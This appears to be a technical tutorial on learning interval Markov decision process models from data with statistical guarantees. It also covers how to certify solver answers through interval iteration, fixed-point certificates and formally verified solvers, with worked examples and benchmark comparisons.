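A model with 1,000 uncertain transitions needs about 61,000 samples of every state-action pair if each probability must be known to within 0.01 and the chance that any interval is wrong must stay below 0.01. Sharper statistical bounds lower this number by about a fifth in the worst case. Estimating only the probabilities that affect the property, and using known relationships between them, can reduce it much further. The guarantee holds only with high probability over the data, and only if the structure of the model is correct.

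### From counts to intervals

Suppose we take an action $n$ times in the same state and reach a certain next state $k$ times. *Hoeffding's inequality* limits the probability that the frequency $k/n$ differs from the true transition probability by more than $c$ to at most $2e^{-2nc^2}$. If we allow an error probability of $\alpha$ for this interval, its half-width is

$$c = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\alpha)}{2n}}.$$

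A guarantee about the whole model requires all the intervals to be right at once. The usual approach divides the total allowed error $\delta$ equally over the $m$ uncertain transitions, so that $\alpha = \delta/m$. The probability that at least one interval is wrong is at most the sum of the individual error probabilities, which is $\delta$. Solving for $n$ gives

$$n = \frac{\ln(2m/\delta)}{2c^2}.$$

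With $m = 1{,}000$, $\delta = 0.01$ and $c = 0.01$, this is $\ln(200{,}000)/0.0002 \approx 61{,}030$. Each sample of a state-action pair counts towards all of its successors, so each pair needs this many samples. If every pair has two successors, the model has 500 pairs and needs about 30 million samples in total.

The number of samples needed depends far more on the required precision than on the size of the model or the confidence level. Halving the half-width from 0.01 to 0.005 quadruples the number to about 244,000 per state-action pair. Having ten times as many transitions, or a tenth of the allowed probability of error, raises it only to about 72,500. Even a half-width of 0.01 may be too coarse. With two successors per pair and a discount factor of 0.99, errors of this size can lower the value by up to half of the highest possible value.

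Ashok, Křetínský and Weininger (2019), in *PAC Statistical Model Checking for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Games*, estimate only lower bounds. This removes the factor 2 inside the logarithm, and the example then needs about 57,600 samples per pair.

Hoeffding's inequality holds for averages of any bounded quantity, whereas the *Clopper–Pearson interval* uses the fact that we are counting successes. After observing $k$ successes, we set its lower end to the success probability at which $k$ or more would occur with probability $\alpha/2$, and its upper end to the one at which $k$ or fewer would. In the example, the Clopper–Pearson interval needs about 49,000 samples if the frequency is near 0.5, and fewer than 10,000 if it is near 0.05. If a successor never appears in 61,000 samples, Hoeffding's upper bound on its probability is 0.01, while the Clopper–Pearson bound is 0.0002.

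By Hoeffding's inequality, the robot at the stiff door needs 1,280 pushes to estimate each of the three probabilities to within 0.05, with a total error probability of 0.01. If it gets through 1,024 times and jams 128 times, the certified lower bound on its chance of eventually reaching the goal by always pushing is 0.833. Clopper–Pearson intervals from the same pushes raise the bound to about 0.858. The point estimates give a chance of 0.889.

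### What the guarantee means

The statement "with confidence 0.99, the robot reaches its goal with probability at least 0.833" contains two probabilities. The 0.833 applies to the robot's runs at the door, while the 0.99 applies to the collection of the data. If 1,000 teams each tested the same door with 1,280 pushes, we would expect at most ten of them to compute intervals that miss a true probability. Those teams' guarantees might be false, and their data might not reveal it.

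Requiring higher confidence lowers the reliability we can certify, but does not change how reliable the robot is. With the same 1,280 pushes, we can certify a reliability of 0.833 with confidence 0.99, or 0.816 with confidence 0.9999.

If the intervals contain the true model, the robust value of every policy is at most its true value. We can therefore use the same data to choose a policy and certify it. Researchers call such results *probably approximately correct*, or PAC, when they also limit how far the computed value can be from the true value.

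The calculation assumes that the samples of each pair are independent draws from one fixed distribution. This assumption fails if the probabilities drift, or if the model leaves out something that affects them. For example, if the door sticks more in wet weather and the state does not include the weather, 1,280 pushes on dry days don't support a guarantee for rainy days.

A guarantee also requires the correct set of possible transitions. Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues (2026) explain in *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* that finitely many samples cannot rule out an unseen transition of arbitrarily small probability, and that such a transition can change the probability of eventually reaching a goal from 0 to 1. An algorithm therefore needs either a list of the possible successors or a known lower bound $p_{\min}$ on every positive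 transition probability. With $p_{\min}$, it can stop looking for new successors once the lower bounds on the observed successors' probabilities sum to more than $1-p_{\min}$. At the door, the Hoeffding lower bounds sum to 0.85, so an unseen fourth outcome could have a probability of up to 0.15.

### Why repeated checks need extra data

An algorithm often collects some data, computes a guarantee, and collects more if the result is too imprecise. Kueffner and colleagues show that many published methods do this incorrectly because they allow the full error probability $\delta$ at every check. Each check is wrong with probability at most $\delta$, but the algorithm has many chances to be wrong, and when it stops depends on the data. For standard intervals, including Hoeffding and Clopper–Pearson, the probability that all of them contain the true value is 0 if the checks go on forever and $\delta$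 is small enough.

The flaw invalidates the proofs, but perhaps it rarely causes a false guarantee in practice. Kueffner and colleagues found no case in which the existing Hoeffding-based programs reliably fail, because Hoeffding's bound is so cautious.

One remedy is to divide the error over the checks as well. Ashok and colleagues give check number $i$ the share $\delta/2^i$. In the example with 1,000 transitions, the tenth check then needs about 96,000 samples per pair to reach a half-width of 0.01, and the twentieth needs about 130,000. Shares proportional to $1/i^2$ shrink more slowly, which lowers these numbers to about 87,000 and 93,000. If the checks come after equal amounts of new data, halving the share each time prevents the intervals from ever shrinking to a point.

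A *confidence sequence* avoids separate checks altogether. It gives an interval after every sample, and with probability at least $1-\delta$ all of these intervals contain the true value, however long the sampling continues. One construction tests every candidate probability $q$ by comparing two predictions of the data:

$$M_t(q) = \prod_{i=1}^{t} \frac{\text{probability of outcome } i \text{ predicted from the earlier outcomes}}{\text{probability of outcome } i \text{ if } q \text{ is true}}.$$

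If $q$ is the true probability, $M_t(q)$ has mean 1 at every time $t$, and the probability that it ever reaches $1/\delta$ is at most $\delta$. We can therefore discard a candidate $q$ as soon as $M_t(q)$ reaches $1/\delta$.

Suppose a coin keeps landing heads, and we predict heads with probabilities 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on. After ten heads, the product of our predictions is 1/11, while a fair coin would produce ten heads with probability 1/1,024. The ratio is about 93, which is below the threshold of 100 for $\delta = 0.01$. An eleventh head raises the ratio to about 171, so we discard the hypothesis that the coin is fair.

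Kueffner and colleagues also apply this test to all successors of a state-action pair at once. Value iteration needs only the worst average of the successors' values, which the algorithm finds by a one-dimensional search. The allowed error probability then has to be divided only among the state-action pairs, not among all transitions.

They compared 20 methods on 16 benchmark models by the number of samples needed to reach a given precision. Averaged over the models, the test on whole distributions needed 1.3 times as many samples as the best method for each model. The method of Ashok and colleagues needed 50 times as many, partly because its schedule starts with rounds of at least 100,000 runs. A version with Hoeffding intervals, the same halving of the error and much shorter rounds needed 22 times as many. Using Clopper–Pearson intervals with shares proportional to $1/i^2$ lowered this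 to 5.9 times.

### Estimating only what matters

If a policy is already fixed, we may not need to estimate transition probabilities. We can run the policy repeatedly and count how often it succeeds. About 23,000 independent runs are enough to certify, with confidence 0.99, that the true success probability is at least the observed frequency minus 0.01, regardless of how many states the model has. This requires every run to end in a reasonable time, and the result applies only to that policy.

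When the data must support a choice between policies, Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft (2024), in *What Are the Odds?*, reduce the number of probabilities to estimate:

- If a pair has only two successors, one estimate determines both probabilities.
- If graph analysis shows that the best policy reaches the goal from a state with probability 0 or 1, the transitions out of that state need no estimate.
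- If the agent can move around within a group of states for as long as it likes and reach any of them with certainty, only the transitions that leave the group matter.
- If a state has a single predecessor, the algorithm can estimate the probability of the two steps together. For the coin that must land heads and then tails, it would count how often the whole procedure succeeds.

Replacing Hoeffding's bound with Clopper–Pearson intervals reduced the number of samples needed by a factor of 1.2 to 1.44 in worst-case calculations. All the improvements together reduced it by a factor of 2 to 134 on nine benchmark properties. The largest reduction was for a protocol by which network devices choose their own addresses, where the new method matched with 455 samples the precision that the old one achieved with 61,140.

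### Projecting the data onto shared parameters

If several transition probabilities depend on the same unknown quantity, data about one transition also helps estimate the others. An established method, *parameter tying*, pools the counts of transitions whose probabilities have the same expression. A method published by Schnitzer and colleagues in May 2026 also uses links between different expressions, such as $x$ and $1-x$, or two weighted averages of the same reliabilities.

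It first computes a confidence interval $[l_f, u_f]$ for each distinct expression $f$, dividing the error over the expressions. It then keeps only the parameter values that agree with all the intervals:

$$\{\theta : l_f \le f(\theta) \le u_f \text{ for every } f\}.$$

If every interval contains its true value, the true parameters lie in this region. The projection therefore doesn't increase the probability of error, and the robust value over the region is a valid lower bound with the same confidence $1-\delta$.

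Suppose that data from one state puts a coin's heads probability $x$ in $[0.4, 0.7]$, and data from another puts its tails probability $1-x$ in $[0.4, 0.7]$. Together, these put both probabilities in $[0.4, 0.6]$. For the procedure that needs heads and then tails, the highest possible success probability falls from 0.49 to 0.36, even if we still choose the two probabilities independently from their intervals, and the lowest remains 0.16.

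Because this linked region is hard to compute with, Schnitzer and colleagues replace it with one of three larger rectangular sets. The tightest allows the parameters to take different values in the region for each state-action pair, which requires solving a linear program for each pair in every round of value iteration. A looser set is defined by the smallest and largest value of each expression, which makes the model an ordinary interval MDP. The loosest is defined only by an interval for each parameter. If the expressions are polynomials, McCormick inequalities first replace the products with linear bounds.

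The experiments used 100,000 simulated runs per model and a confidence level of 0.999. The table shows the bounds on the value of the policy that is optimal in the true model, and the time taken to compute them. The independent intervals already include parameter tying.

| Model and quantity | Independent intervals | Projected, one interval per expression | Projected, parameters chosen per pair |
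|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft avoidance, probability of safe arrival | 0.628 to 0.920 (11 min) | 0.754 to 0.850 (15 min) | 0.769 to 0.838 (74 min) |
| Mars rover, probability of success | 0 to 0.877 (36 min) | 0.599 to 0.635 (38 min) | over 2 hours |
| Betting game, expected coins | 17.5 to 263 (25 s) | 56.5 to 65.5 (53 s) | 56.5 to 65.5 (38 s) |
| Customer engagement, expected cost | 39.1 to 45.4 (70 s) | 41.3 to 43.8 (66 s) | 41.3 to 43.8 (95 s) |

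Using one interval per expression narrowed the range of possible values by a factor of 2.5 to 27, usually with little extra computation. For the rover, the projected intervals certify a success probability of 0.599, while independent intervals from the same data certify nothing. Storing only parameter intervals can be worse than not projecting at all, and in the engagement model it gave a range from 24 to 687. It is useful when there are too many expressions for the other two projections. In a game with 185,209 expressions, it finished in 11 minutes while the other two timed out.

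The projection adds the assumption that the expressions are correct. The data can sometimes provide evidence against this assumption. If no parameter values agree with all the intervals, either an event of probability at most $\delta$ has occurred or the parametric model is wrong. An analysis that treats the intervals as independent would not detect this conflict.

### Updating intervals during use

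Suilen, Parker and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Anytime Learning of Markov Decision Processes*, give up the formal guarantee in exchange for intervals that adapt quickly. Each interval starts from a prior guess $[l, u]$, which counts as much as a certain number of earlier samples. If $k$ of $N$ new samples are successes and the data agree with the guess, the new interval is

$$\left[\frac{\bar n\, l + k}{\bar n + N},\ \frac{\bar n\, u + k}{\bar n + N}\right],$$

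where $\bar n$ is the weight of the guess. If the data contradict the guess, the algorithm uses a smaller weight, and the interval can become wider again. The agent can stop learning at any time and compute a robust policy from the current intervals.

Suppose a robot gets through the door on 80 of 100 pushes. Starting from a guess of almost 0 to almost 1 with $\bar n = 10$, the updated interval is $[0.73, 0.82]$. Hoeffding's inequality, with the allowed error probability divided over three transitions, gives $[0.62, 0.98]$. As the number of pushes $N$ grows, the width of the first interval shrinks in proportion to $1/N$, but the random error in the observed frequency shrinks only in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N}$. After 1,280 pushes, the interval is about 0.008 wide, while the observed frequency typically differs from the true probability by 0.011. This is why Meggendorfer and colleagues object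 that such intervals rule out PAC guarantees.

In six test environments, these intervals were the first to lead to an optimal policy. On a chain of 30 states, both they and the Hoeffding-based intervals recovered from bad early estimates after about 100 runs, while the reinforcement learning algorithm UCRL2 needed about 100,000. The Hoeffding results warrant some caution because the printed formula divides the width of the intervals by the number of transitions, whereas a guarantee requires dividing the error probability by that number. When Suilen and colleagues swapped the transition probabilities partway through learning, only the updating intervals with a cap on the weight of old data led to optimal policies both before and after the change.

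### Environments drawn from a distribution

A drone may face different wind every day, and a guarantee that covers the worst conceivable day could be useless. If each day's wind is drawn independently from a fixed but unknown distribution, we can instead limit the *risk*, which is the probability that the drone performs worse than guaranteed on a new day.

Suppose we test a fixed policy on $N$ days, know its exact success probability on each, and certify the lowest one. The risk is the probability that the policy's success probability on a new day is below the certified value. The probability that this risk exceeds $\varepsilon$ is at most $(1-\varepsilon)^N$. For a confidence of 0.99, we need 90 days to bound the risk by 5% and 459 days to bound it by 1%. If the lowest value among 90 days is 0.9, we can state with confidence 0.99 that the drone succeeds with probability at least 0.9 on at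 least 95% of days. The number of days needed doesn't depend on the size of the model or the number of parameters.

This calculation is a simple case of *scenario optimisation*, which derives guarantees for unseen cases from sampled ones. *Learning Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Markov Decision Processes* (Rickard, Abate and Margellos, 2023) uses it to find a single policy with a guarantee for newly drawn parameters, but the method works only if the sampled environments are known exactly. *Certifiably Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Environments* (Schnitzer, Abate and Parker, 2024) removes this requirement by learning an interval MDP for each test environment and computing a lower bound on the policy's performance there. Its theorem gives a single confidence level that accounts for both possible errors in these bounds and the limited number of environments. The policy must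 come from a separate set of training environments.

The method also lets the user discard the worst environments as outliers. In the example with 90 days, certifying the second-lowest value instead of the lowest raises the risk bound from 5% to about 7%.

### Which construction to prefer

The methods save data in different ways, and their guarantees rest on different assumptions.

| Method | Reported data needs | Computing cost | Main condition |
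|---|---|---|---|
| Structural analysis with sharper intervals | 2 to 134 times fewer samples than plain Hoeffding intervals | A few seconds of preparation | Possible transitions known |
| Test on whole distributions after every sample | 1.3 times the best method's samples, against 50 for the earlier sound method | Thousands of updates per second | Possible transitions known |
| Projection onto parameters | Up to about 10 times fewer runs for the same guarantee | Two linear programs per expression | Correct parametric expressions |
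| Updating intervals | About 100 runs on the chain, against 100,000 for UCRL2 | Simple arithmetic per update | No formal guarantee |
| Scenario-based guarantee | 90 environments for a risk of 5%, plus runs in each | One interval MDP per environment | New environments come from the same distribution |

Researchers disagree about several of these choices. Meggendorfer and colleagues recommend either Clopper–Pearson intervals or the *Wilson score interval* with a continuity correction, and say that both keep the error within the allowed limit. But the Wilson interval relies on a normal approximation, which can fail for rare transitions. Suppose a transition has probability 0.0025 and we sample its state–action pair 1,000 times. The transition occurs ten or more times with probability about 0.0003, and the Wilson interval then lies entirely above the true value. If the allowed error is 0.00001,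 this happens far too often. The Clopper–Pearson interval avoids this problem and needs about as many samples.

They also advise against $L_1$ balls, which UCRL2 uses, because these scale poorly with the number of successors. For two successors, the usual $L_1$ ball gives the same result as Hoeffding's inequality. But the best method in the later comparison by Kueffner and colleagues also treats all successors jointly, so the objection seems specific to the $L_1$ ball.

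For models with shared parameters, an alternative is to fit all parameters at once by least squares and surround the estimate with an ellipsoid. Schnitzer and colleagues conclude in their 2026 paper that projected intervals are consistently tighter. In the engagement model, projected intervals give an expected cost between 41.3 and 43.8, against 38.5 to 47.7 for the ellipsoid. The paper's results for the largest aircraft model are an exception. With one interval per expression in both cases, the ellipsoid gives 0.768 to 0.844, slightly tighter than the 0.754 to 0.850 from projected intervals.

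## When can a solver's numerical answer be trusted as a certificate?

We can trust a solver's answer if a simple, independent calculation proves that the true value is no worse. For discounted reward, one pass of exact arithmetic over the model is enough. For reachability, the same pass proves an upper bound, but proving a lower bound also requires showing progress toward the goal. Without such a check, we can't rely on the answer, because value iteration can stop far from the true value.

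### How value iteration stops too early

For reachability, value iteration starts with the value 0 in every non-target state and repeatedly applies the Bellman equation. Many solvers stop when no value changes by more than a small tolerance, such as 0.001.

Suppose a machine repeats a test until it passes or breaks. Each attempt passes with probability 0.0001 and breaks the machine with probability 0.0001. The two outcomes are equally likely, so the machine eventually passes with probability 0.5. The first round of value iteration raises the value from 0 to 0.0001. This change is below a tolerance of 0.001, so the solver stops and reports 0.0001. If the solver instead divides each change by the current value before comparing it with the tolerance, it stops after 912 rounds and reports 0.083. Each change is 0.9998 times the previous one, so the remaining error is about 5,000 times the last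 change.

A solver can also stop far from the true value when no transition probability is tiny. Haddad and Monmege (2016), in *Interval Iteration Algorithm for MDPs and IMDPs*, describe a walker that starts in the middle of a row of 21 positions and steps left or right with probability 0.5 each. Each later step takes it one position further out or back to the middle, again with probability 0.5 each. The true probability that it reaches the left end before the right is 0.5. With an absolute tolerance of 0.001, PRISM stopped after ten rounds and reported 0.000977 without a warning. With a relative tolerance, it stopped after 780 rounds and reported 0.198, also without a warning.

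Value iteration approaches the answer from below, so these errors are all underestimates. A true requirement such as "pass with probability at least 0.4" might therefore fail the check. Upper limits are more dangerous because the solver can accept a false claim. The machine also breaks with probability 0.5, but the solver would report 0.0001 and accept that it breaks with probability at most 0.01.

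For discounted reward, the remaining error is at most $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ times the last change, so a solver can stop once that change is small enough to guarantee the required precision. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the factor is 99. Requirements with a deadline of $k$ steps take exactly $k$ rounds, so they have no stopping error.

### Closing in from above and below

*Interval iteration* runs value iteration twice, starting once from 0 and once from 1. The true value always lies between the two results, and the solver stops when they are close enough. The name refers to this range, and the method also works for models with exact probabilities.

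For interval models, the solver computes nature's worst choice separately for the lower and upper values, using the sorting procedure described earlier. At the robot's stiff door, both sequences follow the rule $x \leftarrow 0.75 + 0.10x$.

| Round | Lower value | Upper value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| 2 | 0.825 | 0.835 |
| 3 | 0.8325 | 0.8335 |
| 4 | 0.83325 | 0.83335 |

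The gap shrinks by a factor of ten in each round because the robot has to try again with probability 0.10. For the walker, Haddad and Monmege needed 10,548 rounds to get the range from 0.4995 to 0.5005. They prove that the number of rounds is at most

$$I \left\lceil \frac{\log \varepsilon}{\log(1-\eta^I)} \right\rceil,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the required precision, $\eta$ is the smallest positive transition probability, and $I$ is a number of steps within which the process can always finish. For the walker, $I = 10$ and $\eta = 0.5$, so the bound is about 70,700 rounds. Interval iteration is therefore reliable but can be slow. *Sound Value Iteration* (2018) reports an example on which PRISM and Storm each needed roughly 300,000 rounds.

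In Haddad and Monmege's version for interval MDPs, a single player chooses both the actions and the transition probabilities. It can therefore check a fixed policy or establish guarantees for all policies, but it doesn't cover robust synthesis, where the agent and nature have opposite aims.

### Sets of states in which play can remain forever

Suppose the robot at the door can also wait. Its value then satisfies $x = \max(x,\ 0.75 + 0.10x)$. The upper sequence starts at 1 and stays there, because waiting appears to preserve the value 1. The lower sequence still converges to 0.833, so the gap never closes.

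An *end component* is a set of states in which suitable choices can keep the process forever while it moves between all of them. If nature chooses probabilities to keep a fixed policy from reaching its target, every end component outside the target has value 0. If the choices are instead made to reach the target, the algorithm merges each end component into one state and deletes the choices that stay inside it. In the robot example, this deletes the choice to wait and leaves the door as the only option.

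With intervals, the same action may stay in the set or leave it, depending on the probabilities. Haddad and Monmege replace such an action with one copy for each possible exit. In each copy, they raise the exit's lower bound from 0 to $1/d$, where $d$ is the least common denominator of the action's interval bounds. If all bounds are multiples of 0.1, for example, the new lower bound is 0.1. The new bound excludes no vertex of the interval set that uses the exit, because every such vertex gives the exit probability at least $1/d$. The preparation takes polynomial time and doesn't require listing the vertices.

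Merging a set of states can fail in robust synthesis. If nature can set some probabilities to 0, it may trap the agent in one part of the set, so the states may have different values. *Solving Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft, 2024) therefore assumes that the uncertainty set is graph-preserving. Under this assumption, it gives converging upper and lower bounds for intervals, polytopes and curved sets such as $L_2$ balls. For some objectives, including maximum total reward, it also gives a sound stopping rule for polytopes that doesn't need the assumption.

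*Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes* (2026) instead multiplies the upper values by a factor $\alpha < 1$ in every round. This shrinks stuck values but can also push them below the true value. At the door, $\alpha = 0.99$ would give $0.7425/0.901 \approx 0.824$, although the true value is 0.833. An upper value computed this way is therefore not a guaranteed upper bound until we correct for the factor.

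### A certificate for discounted reward

Let $v$ be a vector with one value per state, and let $T(v)$ be the result of inserting $v$ into the right-hand side of the robust Bellman equation for a fixed policy. If $v \le T(v)$ in every state, then $v$ is a lower bound on the robust value. Increasing the entries of $v$ never decreases $T(v)$, so applying $T$ repeatedly gives $v \le T(v) \le T(T(v)) \le \dots$. This sequence converges to the robust value, so $v$ cannot exceed it.

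At the door, with $\gamma = 0.9$ and a reward of 1 for reaching the goal, $T(v) = 0.75 + 0.09v$. The claim $v = 0.824$ passes the test because $T(0.824) = 0.82416$ is larger than $0.824$, while $v = 0.825$ fails because $T(0.825) = 0.82425$ is smaller than $0.825$. The check needs only the model, the policy and one number per state, regardless of how the solver found $v$. It takes about as many operations as one round of value iteration.

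An approximate solution may narrowly violate $v \le T(v)$, but we can repair it. If $v$ exceeds $T(v)$ by at most $\delta$, we subtract $c = \delta/(1-\gamma)$ from every entry. This lowers the left side by $c$ and the right side by only $\gamma c$, so the inequality then holds. With $\delta = 10^{-6}$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, the repair lowers each entry by only 0.0001 on a scale from 0 to 100. The reverse inequality, $v \ge T(v)$, proves an upper bound in the same way.

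### Why a lower bound on reachability needs more

For reachability, we use the undiscounted form of $T$. If $x \ge T(x)$ in every state, $x$ is an upper bound on the probability of reaching the target, because value iteration from 0 starts below $x$ and never exceeds it. At the door, $x = 0.84$ satisfies the condition because $T(0.84) = 0.834$.

The reverse test is not enough for a lower bound, because a non-target state that only returns to itself passes it even with $x = 1$. *Fixed Point Certificates for Reachability and Expected Rewards in MDPs* (Chatterjee, Quatmann and colleagues, 2025) solves this problem by assigning each state a rank. Target states have rank 0. For every other state with a finite rank, each action must have a possible successor with a lower rank. States without a finite rank must have $x = 0$. A non-target state that only returns to itself has no lower-ranked successor,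 so its rank cannot be finite and the certificate with $x = 1$ is rejected.

These conditions prove lower bounds on the minimum probability in an exact MDP. For a lower bound on the maximum probability, at least one action must both keep the expected value of $x$ from decreasing and lead to a lower rank.

Their theorem covers exact probabilities, but it also applies to a fixed policy with intervals, because nature's problem is then itself an MDP. We only need to check, with the earlier test on the interval bounds, that nature cannot avoid all lower-ranked successors. At the door, the probability of moving to the goal is at least 0.75, so the door can have rank 1. The claim $x = 0.833$ then passes, since $T(0.833) = 0.8333$. To certify a robust synthesis result, we can apply the same test to the policy the solver found.

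### Rounding and exact arithmetic

Most solvers use floating-point numbers with about 16 significant digits. Close to the solution, $x$ and $T(x)$ may differ by less than the rounding error, so a correct-looking result can fail the exact test. Subtracting a constant from $x$ does not always help with reachability, because if none of a state's successors is a target or a dead end, the subtraction lowers $x$ and $T(x)$ equally at that state.

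Exact fractions avoid rounding but can become very long. At the door, the lower value gains one decimal digit per round, so 10,000 rounds would produce about 10,000 digits. Certificates avoid this growth because the solver can search with floating-point numbers and the checker then needs only one round of exact arithmetic.

Interval iteration can also recover the exact answer by continuing until only one fraction with a small enough denominator fits between the bounds. But Haddad and Monmege's upper limit on the number of rounds this takes is about 155 billion for the 21-position walker.

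*Directed rounding* keeps the bounds valid by rounding every lower value down and every upper value up. If we round the ends of the model's intervals in the same way, the uncertainty set can only grow, so a guarantee for the rounded model also holds for the original.

Chatterjee and colleagues tested several methods in Storm. Ordinary interval iteration produced many invalid certificates. The best floating-point version combined directed rounding with *smoothing*, which keeps 5% of the old value in each round. This version and a policy iteration that uses exact fractions together certified 396 of 447 instances, with a limit of 15 minutes and 16 GB of memory per run. Producing certificates typically multiplied the running time by up to 2 for exact policy iteration and by 1.5 to 4 for interval iteration. The checks also exposed bugs in Storm during development.

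### Verified checkers and solvers

A checker can contain errors too, so Chatterjee and colleagues proved theirs correct in Isabelle/HOL, a program that verifies every step of a mathematical proof. The checker takes a few seconds for models with up to about 100,000 states and usually less than 30 seconds for models with up to a million.

Another approach is to verify the solver itself. In *A Formally Verified IEEE 754 Floating-Point Implementation of Interval Iteration for MDPs*, Kohlen, Schäffeler and colleagues (2025) used Isabelle/HOL to prove an implementation correct from the mathematical definition down to low-level code with directed rounding. Whenever the implementation stops, the true probability lies between the two bounds it returns. The proof does not guarantee that the rounded bounds come close together, but they reached a precision of $10^{-6}$ on all 49 benchmark instances,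 which had between one million and 100 million states. The verified code was about as fast as the unverified versions.

Kohlen and colleagues' solver still uses unverified code to build the model and merge end components. The step that builds the model from its high-level description is also unverified in Chatterjee and colleagues' system. Both systems accept only exact probabilities, so neither can directly certify an interval model.

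### What solvers for interval models can handle

PRISM's *Uncertain Models* page lists interval Markov chains and interval MDPs, with queries about reachability, LTL formulas and expected rewards. Users specify separately whether the policy and nature maximise or minimise. Suilen and colleagues report that both PRISM and Storm implement algorithms for robust MDPs. But Storm's certificates are for exact MDPs.

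*IntervalMDP.jl* (Mathiesen, Lahijanian and Laurenti, 2024) presents a solver for reachability and discounted reward that can run on graphics processors (GPUs). In nature's filling procedure, the probability that each successor receives depends only on how much the successors before it can take, so the solver computes these running totals in parallel. It also supports exact fractions.

According to Meggendorfer and colleagues, both PRISM's interval solver and IntervalMDP.jl used an unsound stopping rule in 2024. Their own prototype computes lower and upper bounds. *IMPaCT* (Wooding and Lavaei, 2024), a parallel tool that builds interval models of continuous systems, also computes both bounds, using interval iteration, for requirements without a deadline.

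The table shows the largest interval models in two of these comparisons, with solving times that exclude loading.

| Model and task | Solver | Time | How it stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tens of millions of transitions, reachability within 200 steps | IntervalMDP.jl on a GPU | 30 s | After 200 rounds |
| Same | IntervalMDP.jl on a CPU | 372 s | After 200 rounds |
| Same | PRISM | 1,235 s | After 200 rounds |
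| 217,155 states, total reward without a deadline | Prototype of Meggendorfer and colleagues | 88 s | Bounds within $10^{-6}$ |
| Same | PRISM | 40 s | When values barely change |

The GPU result has no stopping error because the task has a deadline. On the model with 217,155 states, the prototype took about twice as long to compute sound bounds as PRISM took to compute its answer, but it was faster than PRISM on two of the other three models in that comparison. The answers agreed on all four models, so an unsound stopping rule does not always cause a wrong result. Meggendorfer and colleagues also solved models with more than a million states in under a minute, but those models used $L_1$ and $L_2$ balls instead of intervals.

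For discounted reward, even a fast solver with an unsound stopping rule can supply a certificate. We round its values to short fractions, subtract the small correction and run the exact check once. If the check passes, the guarantee holds even if the solver made errors.
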